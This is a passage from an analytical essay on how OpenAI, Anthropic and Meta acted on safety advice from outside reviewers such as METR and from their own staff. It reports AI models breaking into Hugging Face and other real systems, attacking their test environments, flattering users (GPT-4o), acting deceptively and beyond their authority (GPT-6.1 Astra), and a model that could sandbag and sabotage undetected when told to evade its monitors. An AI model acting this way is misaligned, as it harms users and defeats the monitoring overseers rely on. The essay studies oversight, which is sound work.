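Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. That is fair on halting development and on internal models. The gap on outside evaluators is smaller than the campaigners suggest, since OpenAI decides under either document whether it needs them. The newer document also covers smaller disasters and adds a category of risk. But of the two sets of rules on dangerous models, only the newer, weaker set carries a legal penalty. Calvin makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, saying its separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

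A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. It may still be worthwhile, because a modest promise backed by a penalty can be more useful than an ambitious one the company can quietly drop. An adviser who wants a safeguard to last should try to get it into the document that regulators can enforce.

The newer framework also commits OpenAI to routines that an outsider can check. The company must assess the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. For its most capable models in Europe, it must decide every six months whether to update its safety report. If it finds it has broken the European code, it must write a plan to fix the breach. The framework names OpenAI OpCo as the responsible company in the United States and OpenAI Ireland as the responsible company in Europe. The Irish company's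 directors oversee the risks for European purposes.

OpenAI chooses the thresholds and decides how much remaining risk is acceptable, using what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It must explain in writing why it finds the risk acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations "as available and appropriate". Neither California's law nor the European code gives outsiders the right to approve a launch in advance. An executive can therefore reject the group's advice and still comply with both, as long as the company has followed its published process and can justify the result.

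### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models and design ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological risk and cyber risk. OpenAI described the change as streamlining.

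OpenAI then disputed the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives both accounts and notes that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. The Next Web admits it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article.

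The two sides largely agree on who does the work now, but disagree on whether several specialists who report to the same head of safety are still a team. The arrangement may not be entirely new. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams already shared the preparedness work and that the company had brought all its governance under the Safety Advisory Group. But Dylan Scandinaro's job did change in the summer. He had run the Preparedness team since February 2026, and now has the narrower job of studying AI that improves itself.

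Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached a critical threshold, and leadership makes the final decision. The old team therefore did not formally "own" that decision, although The Next Web argues that it did. The reorganisation took no formal power away from anyone, but it may have affected the quality of the advice, because the group depends on whoever runs the tests and writes the reports.

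The case for spreading safety work across teams is that specialists who sit with the engineers see problems earlier, while a central team can end up filing warnings without acting on them. The case against is that specialists may miss a danger that spans their fields. The models that attacked Hugging Face combined skill at hacking with behaviour nobody had asked for, so an expert on either subject alone might have missed how serious the combination was. A central team might also have missed it, since OpenAI still had one when the models began to misbehave.

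OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by saying who compares risks across subjects and whether that person can go straight to the Safety Advisory Group. It could start by naming its Head of Preparedness, whom the Frontier Governance Framework lists among those who can propose changes to it.

### Advice or a veto

The best argument for advisory groups is that one person is accountable for the result. If a launch goes wrong at OpenAI, the chief executive can't say that the Safety Advisory Group approved it, because the group only makes recommendations. Advisers without a veto may also be franker. If they could block a product worth billions, executives would have a strong reason to pressure them or to appoint agreeable people. Advisers with a veto might also become too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster but would never hear about a safe model they had delayed for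 six months.

Those arguments assume that an executive who hears good advice will want to act on it. She may not if other people would suffer most of the harm. Suppose a company plans 100 launches, and a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm. The chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent for 95 of the launches and 3 per cent for the other five. Holding a launch back to add safeguards costs 10 units and removes the risk. Society would want the company to hold back only the five riskier launches, which have an expected harm of 30 units each, compared with 1 unit for each of the others.

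But if the company would bear only a fifth of the harm, the executive counts 6 units of harm for each risky launch instead of 30, and launches all 100. That leaves society 100 units worse off than necessary (five launches at 30 − 10 each). More advice would not help, since she already knows the risks.

A committee with a veto could stop the five risky launches, but it would lose 9 units each time it held back a sound one. It would do better than the executive as long as it held back no more than 11 of the 95 sound launches. If a disaster did 3,000 units of harm and the company bore a tenth of it, the committee could hold back 57 sound launches and still do better. The case for a veto is strongest where outsiders would bear most of the harm, as with a biological weapon or an attack on critical infrastructure, and where the committee doesn't hold back too many sound launches.

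OpenAI has both an advisory group and a committee of part-time directors with a veto. This arrangement makes sense if the committee learns what the group recommended. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can ask for reports, but nobody has to tell it when leadership has rejected the group's advice. A rule that every rejection goes to the committee, with the executive's reasons, would take almost no effort to follow. One accountable person would still make the decision, and the directors would have a short list of cases to examine.

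OpenAI could add such a rule as it rewrites its Preparedness Framework. It announced the rewrite in August 2026, after finding that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models, and it has not said who decided to slow work on Astra. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward.

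By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described determinations that "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and that the board's committee oversees. Under the 2025 framework, by contrast, the group reviews every launch within its scope. If "may" is deliberate, leadership could choose when to ask for advice under the new rules, and the committee would need to know about the launches where leadership did not ask for it.

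## What AI developers did with outside reviewers' recommendations

Outside reviewers usually cannot repeat the work they advise an AI developer on, and they rely on material the developer chooses to show them. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 produced the fullest public record of what a developer did with such advice.

gpt-oss is a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further. OpenAI cannot recall a copy or add safeguards to it later, so it wanted to know beforehand how dangerous someone could make the larger model. Its staff trained a version to comply with harmful requests and to score as high as possible on tests of biological and hacking skill. If even that version fell short of the "High" threshold in the Preparedness Framework, an attacker with weaker tools would probably fall short too.

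OpenAI asked the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR to check this method. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained that few organisations outside the major AI companies could run such experiments. The reviewers saw an early draft of the research paper, details of the training data and results from an earlier experiment on another model, and had an hour to question the researchers. The researchers received advice from all three reviewers, and the Safety Advisory Group also received METR's. The group concluded that the model did not reach High.

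### Eight or nine out of seventeen

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but the rows of METR's table add up to eight. The last column here is METR's totals minus its urgent items.

| Kind of advice | Adopted, all items | Adopted, urgent items | Adopted, other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability) | 5 of 7 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
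| Additional evaluations | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Mitigations | 0 of 1 | – | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 8 of 17 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 |

The ninth is probably a request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR counts as partly addressed. The adoption rate is therefore 47 or 53 per cent, depending on whether the ninth counts as adopted.

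OpenAI's adoption of METR's recommendations followed urgency more closely than topic. It adopted five of the six items METR had marked as urgent and three of the other eleven, perhaps because it dealt with the urgent ones first and ran out of time. OpenAI also seems to have preferred advice on elicitation to advice on extra tests, but much of that difference may come from urgency, since METR had marked four of the seven elicitation items as urgent and only one of the six extra tests. Choosing items at random would also produce a difference at least that large about one time in five.

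METR published the wording of the urgent items only:

| What METR asked for | What OpenAI did | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More checks on ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Corrected a version that overstated scores, and reran every model | Implemented |
| Training data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures into which another model had introduced errors | Implemented |
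| Plots of how biology and cyber scores rise when a model gets more attempts | Published them for one test | Implemented |
| The assumptions about a poorly resourced attacker's computing power, skill and data | Defined them in the paper | Implemented |
| How often the model refused, before and after the extra training | Published graphs and described the training | Implemented |
| Clear criteria for "High" capability, and reasons for including ProtocolQA | Gave a reason for keeping ProtocolQA, but published no criteria | Partly addressed |

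METR gave OpenAI credit for adding the plots, although OpenAI wrote that it had added them for both biology and cyber tests and METR found them for only one. A stricter count would give OpenAI credit for four of the six recommendations.

### The criteria that OpenAI kept private

The missing criteria matter because a model's classification can depend on which experts its developer compares it with. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model it tried on a multiple-choice test of practical biological know-how beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63 per cent, but none beat the 80 per cent scored by the experts' consensus answers. On another test, of mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert as its indicative threshold. By that standard, every model would have passed the know-how test.

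A single test would not settle the matter, but OpenAI's o3 model had already come close to the threshold. It beat the expert comparison score on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR therefore wanted to know how many tests a model had to pass and whose scores it would be compared with.

OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process" covering test results, threat models, safeguards and more. METR raised the point again after OpenAI published its paper. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but it did not share the numbers, the reasoning or the procedure for registering them. METR had asked only that OpenAI state the thresholds clearly, not to judge whether they were right.

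Fixing a threshold in advance stops a developer from changing it after seeing the score, but outsiders can confirm this only if they saw the threshold before the test. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and not change them. Because new tests keep appearing, it suggests instead that developers update their thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. OpenAI could show its thresholds to a reviewer under the confidentiality agreement it already uses, without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

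### What OpenAI declined

OpenAI received 22 recommendations from the three reviewers, acted on 11 and declined 11. It told METR why it had declined items, but published reasons for only three, all of which a reviewer had called urgent. None of those three recommendations matches the six that METR called urgent, so they presumably came from SecureBio or Kang.

- One reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in some places and expected little gain from repeating all the tests.
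- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI answered that it measured something no other test did, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
- OpenAI also declined to estimate how far an open model could fill in for closed models that refuse harmful requests. Its closed models already refused almost none of the harmless stand-in tasks it used for testing, so it expected to learn little.

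These answers are reasonable, and the reply on ProtocolQA shows why an adviser should not expect full adoption. METR asked OpenAI to check the test and train for it, which made sense only if OpenAI kept the test, so OpenAI could not have satisfied everyone.

The published totals are slightly inconsistent. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from the 22 leaves five from the other reviewers, but subtracting METR's six urgent items from OpenAI's 12 leaves six. OpenAI's list of adopted items has ten entries instead of 11. Someone probably merged or split items, which is easy to do when recommendations are not numbered. The wording of 11 of METR's 17 recommendations is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the count.

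### How the terms shaped the result

Before the review began, OpenAI decided that a recommendation would be in scope only if it would improve elicitation or add tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and needed no more than 14 business days and data that OpenAI could obtain. The adoption rate of about half is less impressive because OpenAI had already excluded anything slow. The rate also doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated advice to spend three months on a better test.

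METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights, so its review could not recommend waiting. OpenAI's guidelines at first invited suggestions about mitigations but later stopped doing so, which probably explains why METR's list contains only one. OpenAI also excluded actors with more money and skill than its definition allowed. For example, METR did not examine how dangerous it could be if a biology start-up heavily retrained the model for its own research and then published the result.

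A confidentiality agreement required METR to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR did not change its conclusions, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. It removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The comparison was part of METR's discussion of the request for clear criteria, the only urgent item that OpenAI had not fully met.

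These terms seem to be normal for OpenAI. In November 2025 it published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors, who must get written approval before publishing. The contracts treat the output of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the contract terms as confidential. Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that no payment depends on the findings. METR accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it free access to their models.

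### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic asked METR to review its written argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of their own. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It first saw a draft of Anthropic's report on 20 August and published its review on 28 October, after both sides had revised their documents several times.

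An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR called an issue significant if it cast real doubt on a claim but did not overturn the report's conclusion. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic must have resolved more than 11 of the original ones.

The most useful change came after METR asked whether training had put pressure on the reasoning that the models write out as they work, which can make that reasoning a worse guide to what a model is doing. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that this might be wrong and revised parts of the report. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It completed only one interview before publishing and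 found no substantial inconsistencies.

Anthropic also asked METR to check the passages the company had removed from the public version. METR judged the removals reasonable but asked for a summary of some of the missing material. Anthropic supplied part of this summary, and readers could then see what kind of evidence METR had relied on.

Three significant issues stayed open, including whether a model could tell that it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests less reassuring. METR recommended tests of this ability, better records of incidents and more predictions of each model's capabilities.

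The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, was already public when METR reviewed it. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* in March 2026, with a companion review of the version it first received. Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. For example, the original version had considered only one stage of training as a likely source of misaligned aims, and had been vague about the abilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

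METR's main disagreement was still about whether the model recognised tests, five months after METR first raised the subject in public. METR also found too few predictions that a test could prove wrong. It recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all internal use of its coding agent, instead of about 10 per cent, and stop relying on a survey of 16 employees to rule out dangerous abilities. Two weeks later METR published its own test of Anthropic's internal monitoring. This matches another of its recommendations, but the work had probably begun before the advice appeared.

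The survey was also the main subject of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic had written that none of the 16 respondents believed Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had at first answered differently, and Anthropic had followed up with them, but one never answered the question directly. METR objected to Anthropic's statement, then dropped the issue from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

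The lowest answer in the survey was a chance of less than 50 per cent, so the results could not show whether employees put the chance at 40 per cent or below 1 per cent. METR recommended adding a "very unlikely" option of less than 1 per cent, surveying more people and using more neutral wording. To make these changes, Anthropic would have to run another survey rather than edit the report.

| METR's review | Issues dropped after Anthropic's changes | Issues left in the final version |
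|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A net fall of 8 minor and 3 significant | 9 minor, 3 significant |
| March 2026 | 6 minor, 2 significant | 9 minor, 6 significant |
| May 2026 | 1 minor, 1 significant | 3 minor, 4 significant |

METR dropped the issues in the last two rows before the public reports had changed. In March it had read the revised text, but in May it was relying on changes it expected. The NTSB would have recorded both responses as acceptable but kept the issues open until the revised reports appeared.

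In both 2026 reviews, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but not entirely because of Anthropic's evidence. In May it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. It was reassured partly by its own tests, and partly because people had used the model for months with no credible report of it automating research. Evidence from months of use exists only after a release, so a review that depends on it comes too late to affect the decision to release.

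Anthropic could have vetoed publication of these two reviews but did not. METR says it wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. In March METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about Anthropic's training, and in May it removed nothing. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if one had never appeared. METR published its original reviews beside the updated ones, so readers can see what it had objected to before the company responded.

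### Which advice the companies took up

OpenAI changed its training data, fixed a test and published more results, but did not publish the threshold for classifying a model as High. Anthropic rewrote arguments and supplied missing facts, but in March METR noted that it had still not said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion. Both companies seem more willing to improve their methods than to say what result would change their minds.

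Developers may be less willing to publish a threshold than to improve a test's training data, because a published threshold obliges them to explain themselves whenever they want to release a model that exceeds it. This is only a guess, and Anthropic did satisfy METR's request to be clearer about the abilities that sabotage would require.

The evidence that companies resist disclosure is weaker. METR classed two requests for openness, one about refusals and one about the assumed attacker, as elicitation, and OpenAI met both. If they were moved to "other information", the number of requests met in that category would rise from one of three to three of five, the same as for the remaining elicitation requests.

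This small sample comes from one reviewer and two companies that agreed to the reviews and helped set their terms. It leaves out companies that refuse outside review, as well as recommendations kept private under confidentiality agreements. The industry-wide adoption rate is probably lower than these cases suggest, though nobody has the records to check.

### Later reviews

In May 2026 METR published a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had more access and more editorial independence than in its earlier reviews. It planned to repeat the study late in the year. A repeat with the same companies could show which recommendations they adopted, provided METR lists its recommendations in the first study and checks each of them in the second.

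Outside review is still optional in some cases where it would be useful. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate several incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

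That investigation produced a result before METR had made any recommendations. Anthropic had found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that, while gathering material for METR in August, the company found a fourth in a batch the scan had missed. As with the question about training pressure, Anthropic discovered its mistake because an outsider wanted to see the evidence. A tally of recommendations would leave out both discoveries, so a reviewer should also record what the company corrected while answering questions.

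A record of how developers responded to recommendations should include the dates of their changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes changes that the company had already made while it was still planning the METR review. If METR later recommends any of them, Anthropic could report that it adopted the recommendation immediately, even though it made the change before the review.

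## What AI developers did with their own staff's safety advice

METR counted the recommendations it made to OpenAI, but nobody publishes a similar count of advice from a developer's own testers, researchers and policy staff. Outsiders learn of this advice when a company explains a mistake, a court releases documents, a journalist finds a source or an employee leaves. Many of these accounts come from people in a dispute with the company.

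### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, let a small number of users try the new version, and had experienced staff talk to it. The automated results generally looked good and the users liked the model, but some staff testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots. OpenAI decided that the testers' impressions were not enough to hold the update back. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, could see by Sunday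 that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI has since called the launch "the wrong call", without naming the person who made it.

The people deciding on the launch could not check the testers' unease, which made it what Aghion and Tirole call soft information. The testers also made no request. If a tester had asked for a particular comparison, such as how the old and new versions answered 50 people with bad business plans, the launch team would have had something to do before deciding.

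Even a vague warning deserved some weight. Suppose, using invented figures, that one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and that testers feel something is off in 60 per cent of faulty updates and 20 per cent of sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.18) = 25 per cent. A successful user trial should reassure the company only if faulty updates tend to do worse in trials than sound ones, and they may not, because users may enjoy flattery. If 90 per cent of faulty updates and 60 per cent of sound ones did well with users, a good trial would raise the chance of a fault further, to 0.054/(0.054 + 0.108) = 33 per cent.

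OpenAI's testers had not stopped the update, but they helped to change the launch rules for later ones. OpenAI promised to treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement and the user trial looked good. It also said that it would give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether OpenAI keeps these promises, because it might never disclose a launch that it blocked on a tester's hunch.

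### The "adult mode"

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversation to adults, only hours after the company had introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a January 2026 briefing at which the council unanimously opposed the plan. OpenAI had already told the members that it meant to go ahead, but they argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way in.

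Employees raised concerns about compulsive use and the loss of real relationships. The software that estimates users' ages had at times classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. ChatGPT has about 100 million under-age users a week, so at that error rate the software would class about 12 million of them as adults.

OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, and then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Later that month the company shelved the feature without setting a new date, and said it would first study the long-term effects of such chats.

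OpenAI shelved erotic ChatGPT about two months after the council objected to it, but others had objected too. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers had trouble filtering out illegal material once they trained models on sexual content. Some staff doubted that the feature served the company's mission, and some investors thought it offered too little profit to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation. Any of these problems might have been enough to stop the launch, so the outcome matches the council's advice but does not show that the advice caused it. OpenAI also kept the option of launching later, so the NTSB would probably leave such a recommendation open.

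### Astra's cyber abilities

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, its next model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company would expand its safety tests and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model even during development, so on paper the company had little choice. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted days before a further pause that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

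OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. During the pause, it isolated its systems better and expanded monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work under tighter controls, but held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set new security requirements. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, while some smaller experiments were still on hold at the start of September. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the breach.

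On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model with added safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In staff tests where a model could attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving its assigned task, Sol tried to do so 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI added monitoring that can stop the model if it seems to be acting without permission.

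OpenAI has not published its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so outsiders can compare its actions only with the framework. OpenAI says it did what the framework required, but the only account is its own, and the company also judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

Advice on monitoring fared less well. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, says he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning its models write out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

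OpenAI was open about the problem. It found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall, and it found no sign that Astra was concealing its reasoning inside ordinary text. But it released Astra with the weakness Korbak had warned about while it was still investigating. This was partial adoption, and possibly a sensible choice if the better behaviour outweighed the poorer monitoring. However, a company relies partly on monitoring to find out whether the behaviour is better.

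### The withheld successor

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, in late September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, after researchers flagged problems in testing. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision on the record. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations.

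Jain said the new model gave up less easily on hard tasks, but did not meet the standard for staying within its authority or telling users clearly what it had done. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model also tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

This is the clearest case of full adoption. It also fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, since deception was on the list of faults that would block a launch. But it was an easier test of that promise than another sycophantic update would be, because this model had failed measured evaluations and nobody had to stop the launch on a feeling that something was wrong.

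### Meta and Anthropic

The best public record from another developer comes from a lawsuit against Meta. New Mexico's attorney general obtained internal messages about Meta's AI companions, chatbots that play a character to keep users company. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages. In January 2024, shortly before the release, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to letting adults create under-age romantic characters. Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this. Other employees wanted parents to be able to turn the chatbots off.

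The messages suggest that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accepted some of this advice. He reportedly wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using under-age characters for romance. But according to the summary of a February 2024 meeting, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed", and the next month two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* also distinguishes between the restrictions he supported and those he opposed.

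Meta did not fully carry out even the part of the advice that Zuckerberg had accepted. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found sexualised under-age characters among Meta's chatbots. In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to the companions until it had built a new version. This went further than the parental controls that staff had asked for, but came almost two years later, after press investigations and a backlash in Congress.

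The attorney general chose the documents to win a case, and Meta says he cherry-picked them. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages the state cited. One employee wrote that managers had refused parental controls "stating Mark decision", but managers sometimes use a chief executive's name to end an argument. Even so, the messages show what the safety staff asked for, which company announcements rarely do.

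The public evidence on Anthropic shows its decisions but not the advice behind them. When Anthropic released a safer version of its Mythos model in June 2026, a product head told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Outsiders cannot tell whether its safety staff had asked for exactly that or for much more.

### Speaking up from inside

People who resign in protest usually criticise a company's whole approach, which makes their advice hard to classify. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions, resigned in May 2024. He complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. In February 2026, safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety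 shake-up*.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he helped to draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He wanted AI companies to adopt the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear power and aviation.

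Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes Robinson calling his colleagues smart and hard-working, and he did not accuse them of bad faith. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but thought the company's speed made this next to impossible.

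In Aghion and Tirole's model, haste gives a subordinate more control if only the superior is short of time, but a fast launch schedule also leaves the subordinate less time to find anything out. In the pressing plant example, the analyst's proposal prevailed on 56 per cent of questions, and neither she nor the manager knew the answer to 14 per cent. If haste cut the manager's chance of knowing the answer from 30 to 10 per cent and the analyst's from 80 to 40, her proposal would prevail on 36 per cent of questions, and neither would know the answer to 54 per cent. The model assumes that nothing happens when neither knows the answer, but a company with a launch date may release the product anyway.

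An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The Astra cases support this for the launches where someone found a problem. Robinson's complaint is partly that staff working at such a pace will find too few problems.

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety staff whose letter described their colleagues' fear of speaking up. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

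OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" (reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). They gave no details, saying they generally keep employment matters private. They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said many of their researchers already worked productively with outside safety groups.

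The researchers regard the stated reasons as a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes he was fired for his warnings about monitoring. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing its intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that, according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

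Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while giving good safety advice, and a company can enforce the rule more strictly against people who have been a nuisance. Outsiders can't settle the question because neither side has published the evidence. Still, employees who work with outside reviewers now have good reason to ask what the rules allow.

Fear of dismissal is likely to silence moderate concerns first. Suppose, in another invented example, that an employee thinks speaking up has a 20 per cent chance of preventing a harm, and that she values keeping her job at 100 units. If she puts the risk of dismissal at 2 per cent, she will speak up when preventing the harm is worth more than 10 units to her, because 0.2 × 10 = 0.02 × 100. If she puts the risk at 8 per cent, that threshold rises to 40 units. She would still report a looming disaster, but she would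 no longer report a model that seems slightly off.

The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to continue supporting open discussion between its researchers and outside groups. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with those groups. OpenAI said that it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with assessors. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. Publishing the rules for employees would be better evidence of its sincerity, and OpenAI could do it quickly.

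### Does commercial pressure always win?

OpenAI has not always given in to commercial pressure. It shelved the adult mode, slowed Astra and withheld its successor. In July 2025 it also postponed gpt-oss to run more safety tests, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025).

But none of these decisions was clearly expensive. GPT-6 Astra was on sale within weeks of the slowdown, and customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol in the meantime. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it had been selling GPT-6 Astra for less than a month. OpenAI gives gpt-oss away, so a month's delay cost little in sales. Altman had suggested that erotic content would increase revenue, but some investors opposed the adult mode, and OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

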